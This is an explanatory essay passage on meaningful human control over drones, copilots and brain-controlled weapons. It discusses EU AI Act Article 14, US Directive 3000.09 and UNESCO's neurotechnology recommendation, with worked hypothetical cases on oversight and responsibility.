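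The reasons a system tracks need not be the operator's. A drone that will not enter an airport's airspace can meet the tracking condition by responding to lawmakers' reasons, even while the operator is pushing the stick forwards. Meeting the condition does not guarantee good behaviour. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon is under control and the commander is to blame.

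Tracing requires one person to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Nobody meets this condition if programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

People can also be responsible for an outcome because of something they did or failed to do earlier. Drunk drivers may be unable to control the car when they crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink. In the same way, pilots have a duty to check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. Having a person present is not enough for meaningful human control, as in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of someone whose whole task is to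 press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act includes similar ideas in its rules for high-risk AI systems. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

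- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such a system's output (automation bias);
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

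What counts as a safe state depends on the machine. A cursor can simply stop, but a drone has to hover or land.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to Pala's *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (2026), those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products.

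Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to many of the machines that operators steer or supervise. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, the Act leaves products such as cars, tractors and civil aircraft mainly to their own safety laws. Under the 2024 wording that the Institute reproduces, the drafters of rules under those laws must take the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, "into account". The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a brain-controlled weapon.

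Compliance will be hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. For example, operators could explain automation bias correctly in a written test and still accept the next wrong output. Planted errors, like those Durso's controllers faced, would be a better test.

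### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and established training. In its summary, the department adds that people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

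The directive does not set a level of judgment for any particular weapon. CNAS (2023) notes that the phrase did not change between the 2012 and 2023 versions and has been central to the US position in talks at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the new version a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the old one. Supporters of the term "control" also find "judgment" too passive, because a person can judge that an attack is wrong and have no means of stopping it.

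The wording may change soon because a presidential memo ordered an updated directive in June 2026, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The 2023 version still appears to be in force. The term "autonomous weapons" is also in dispute, as Tan argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to a tactile vest for the operator of a camera drone. It also excludes munitions that the operator guides manually, such as wire-guided ones. A missile that a soldier steers by motor imagery might fall under this exclusion. But if software determines most of the course, as it does in many BCI systems, the guidance is hardly manual, and the weapon looks more like a semi-autonomous one.

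### The UNESCO recommendation on neurotechnology

Article 14 and the directive treat the operator as a safeguard for other people. The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology also protects the operator. UNESCO's 194 member states adopted it in November 2025 as the first global standard in the field. It is not legally binding, but Inside Privacy reports that it addresses companies and research organisations as well as governments, and that it covers devices from design to disposal.

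CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* reports that the recommendation urges governments to protect mental privacy and, most relevant to operators, to prevent misuse of the technology in employment. It also warns of products that can influence behaviour or foster dependency. The UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) lists surveillance, coercion, and military or security use among the risks of misuse.

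The two aims can conflict. An employer could argue that recording operators' EEG helps keep them alert, which effective oversight requires, and an operator could object that the recording exposes their mental state. Article 14 does not require brain monitoring, so it would not settle the matter in the employer's favour.

### Five questions for any interface

Together, these texts suggest five questions for a vest, a joystick or an EEG cap.

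| Does the interface help the operator to… | Where the question comes from | Example of a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| notice that something is wrong? | Article 14 on detecting anomalies; tracking of facts | The automation switches off without any signal |
| understand what the machine is doing and what it can't do? | Article 14 on limitations and interpretation; tracing | The operator feels a vibration but can't tell what it means |
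| decide whether the machine should go on? | Article 14 on overriding; Directive 3000.09 on judgment | The operator confirms by reflex whatever the software proposes |
| intervene in time? | Article 14 on stopping | The stop command takes longer than the accident |
| answer for the result? | Tracing | Nobody can establish whether the operator gave the command |

"In time" goes beyond the wording of Article 14, which requires a way to stop the system but sets no time limit. Any sensible reading has to include timing, because a stop button that takes effect only after a crash cannot prevent it.

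The operator's own feeling of control is no substitute for any of the five, as the drivers studied by George and colleagues illustrate.

### A vest whose sensors miss a hazard

Suppose an operator supervises four drones and wears a vest that vibrates when one of them approaches an obstacle. The software detects trees and buildings well but cannot detect thin wires. One drone flies towards a power line, the vest does not vibrate, and the drone hits the line.

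The vest fails the first part of the tracking test because it did not vibrate when a hazard was present. The operator also could not tell that a warning was missing, since a still vest felt the same whether the air was clear or the sensor could not detect a hazard. An operator who relied on the vest had no reason to look at the screen, so they could not notice the line or intervene. The Cranfield experiment could not reveal this problem because its vest made no errors.

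A designer might add a faint pulse every few seconds to confirm that the system is working. This would expose a dead battery or a failed sensor, but not a wire that a working sensor cannot detect. To avoid such wires, the operator needs a second source of information or a limit on where the drones fly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that designers can help meet the tracking condition by changing the environment, for example by giving automated cars lanes without cyclists. The operator's employer could similarly keep the drones away from power lines.

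Who answers for the crash depends on what people knew before the flight.

| Before the flight | Where responsibility traces to |
|---|---|
| The operator knew that the sensors miss wires and chose the route anyway | The operator |
| The employer knew, and told the operator to work without screens | The employer |
| The manufacturer knew, and left it out of the manual | The manufacturer |
| The engineers knew but thought that safety was the operator's job, and the operator accepted that job but believed the vest detected everything | Nobody meets the tracing condition |

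Only the last row shows a gap in responsibility, and good documentation and training would close it. The training would have to include hazards that the vest misses, because operators who have felt only correct warnings will probably overestimate the vest.

### A copilot that picks the target

Success rates alone do not show that a copilot like the one UCLA built for a cursor tracks the user's reasons. If a robot brings a paralysed man a glass of water at every meal, and he wants water at 90 meals out of 100, the robot is right 90 per cent of the time even though his wishes have no effect on what it does.

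Testing for tracking means changing what the user wants and checking whether the outcome changes too. The UCLA cursor task partly passes this test because the outcome varied with the target, though only within a fixed list.

The robot arm would find it harder to meet Article 14, if it counted as high-risk, because the user could not cancel its automatic grasp and Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the output in any particular situation. This hardly matters when the arm is handling coloured blocks on a table, but with a kettle the robot should wait for a confirmation that the user can give more reliably than the original command.

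The standard also depends on whose reasons count. A man who wants a drink should have the main say in which one, though he may be happy to let software handle the rest. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. By that reasoning, a copilot that keeps pulling towards the cup while the user resists fails more seriously in a hospital than in a computer game.

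When the copilot picks targets for an armed drone, the people with the most at stake are those who could be hit, not the operator. A list of three vehicles implies that all three are lawful targets, and the operator who picks one may never check whether they are. The interface needs a "none of these" option that is as easy to choose as the others. It should also show the evidence for each target, such as the video, so that the operator can reject any the software got wrong.

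Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or bodies. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. This rule is a possible model for controlling autonomous systems, but two checks help only if they are independent. If both people see the copilot's choice before they see the video, the second may repeat the first one's mistake.

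### A brain signal that comes before deliberation

Some brain signals, such as the error-related potential, occur before the person has had time to think. In a hypothetical case, an armed drone's software reads a similar signal, one that occurs when a soldier recognises something as a threat. A figure appears with a long object on one shoulder. The soldier's brain responds after 0.3 seconds, but the soldier takes 1.5 seconds to see that the object is a rake.

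If the software fires at 0.5 seconds, the rake makes no difference. Like the agoraphobic's body, the weapon does not respond to the person's strong reason against the action. If the software instead points the camera at the figure and waits, the soldier still benefits from the quick response and can act on what they see next.

A fast response can still be a responsible action. A driver who brakes for a child does so before deliberating, but the braking is still the driver's own action, because years of practice have made the reflex sensitive to the right things and the driver can lift their foot if the child turns out to be a shadow. A brain response to threat may be triggered by the wrong things, such as surprise or someone's clothing. Researchers would have to show which features trigger it before anyone could call it a judgment.

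A soldier deciding whether to fire may imagine doing it. This has no effect on a trigger, but a motor-imagery decoder might classify it as a command to fire. The interface needs a way to distinguish imagining a shot from deciding to take it, and the obvious way is to require a separate action to arm the weapon.

An involuntary signal is much easier to justify for stopping a machine than for other commands, because the person can restart the machine after thinking. This does not hold when stopping is itself dangerous, as it is for a car on a motorway.

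Someone who knowingly puts on a headset that acts on involuntary signals may still be responsible for what follows. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that people who decide an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. But the wearer is responsible only if they understood the risk and could have refused. If a soldier wears the headset under orders, responsibility traces back to whoever gave the order, provided that person understood what the headset does.

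### The dispute over brain-controlled weapons

The case for brain-controlled weapons rests largely on the speed of combat. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that envisions AI starting actions while people monitor them and states that the speed of future warfare may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but that will be hard to sustain if people are too slow. A faster link between soldier and weapon might then be the only way to keep a person involved. It could also free the soldier's hands, the advantage that Barnea of Israel's defence ministry emphasised.

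Under one influential view of human control, held by the philosopher Peter Asaro, a person has to make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. If attacks unfold in seconds, that person needs a fast way to express the decision.

The main weakness is that expressing the decision is seldom the slow part. Suppose a soldier has 4 seconds to respond to an approaching drone, and needs 1 second to notice it, 2 to judge whether it is hostile and 0.5 to press a button. A BCI with no delay would save half a second. The MIT error detector and T5's implant were both slower than the button. Any larger saving would have to come from noticing or judging, and Directive 3000.09 requires people to do the judging.

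A future interface that sends information to the brain might help operators notice things sooner, as DARPA hopes. That would improve control by leaving more time for judgment. This is a reason to build better warnings, but it gives no reason to connect the trigger to the brain.

According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the lawyer Mark Roorda disagrees with Asaro and holds that commanders can keep control without anyone deciding at the moment of attack, provided they follow proper targeting procedures when they plan the operation. A fast link is unnecessary if Roorda is right. Asaro's view requires a real decision close to the time of attack, and a brain response half a second after an alert may not qualify. The case for the BCI depends on situations in which a person has time to decide properly but not to move a finger, and these are probably rare.

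Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that Roorda's procedures are enough at present. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to assess before using an autonomous weapon, including whether staff could deactivate it immediately and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. With a brain-controlled weapon, the general would also have to assess the soldier's decoder, including how well it was working that day.

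Opponents first argue that speed leaves too little time for deliberation. A faster link could instead allow more, because a soldier who can transmit a decision half a second sooner can spend that half second thinking. But armed forces that buy the link to fire sooner will probably use it that way. Saxon warns that the military advantage of speed may influence how much human judgment they consider acceptable, and the revised US doctrine presents a faster tempo of operations as a benefit of AI.

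Their second argument concerns responsibility. An unlawful strike could have happened because the soldier decided to fire, because the soldier thought about firing without deciding to, or because the decoder misread something unrelated. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention. Pulling a trigger is good evidence of intention, much better than a decoded command.

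A defender of these weapons can reply that ordinary weapons malfunction too, and that software could log every command with the decoder's confidence. The log would help, but, as with alarms about a robot's errors, how much it proves depends on how rare the real ones are. Suppose a soldier intends to fire once in 100 hours of wearing the headset, and the decoder detects 99 per cent of such commands. If it also issues one false command per 100 hours, the share of logged commands that the soldier intended is

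0.99 / (0.99 + 1) ≈ 50%

For that share to reach 99 per cent, false commands would have to fall to one every 10,000 hours. If the decoder checks once a second, that is one error in 36 million checks. The confidence score doesn't solve the problem, because it comes from the decoder whose reading is in doubt.

The defender still has a good point that a commander who fields a weapon with a known error rate cannot blame the decoder, so someone can be responsible even when the soldier's intention is unclear. But this works only if the commander knew the error rate under combat conditions. Laboratory error rates are a poor substitute because stress and movement change the signals. The soldier may also be blamed unfairly, because the soldier is the easiest person to identify after a strike and may know the least about how the decoder works.

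Opponents have the better case where the brain signal starts an attack by itself. Their objections are much weaker if the signal only points a camera, steers an unarmed drone or aborts a strike, because the soldier can still correct a mistake before it hurts anyone. A physical switch for firing would keep the evidence of intention, but soldiers would lose the hands-free control that made the BCI attractive. Soldiers who need both hands could confirm by voice, which is slower than a brain signal might one day be but leaves a record that a court can understand.
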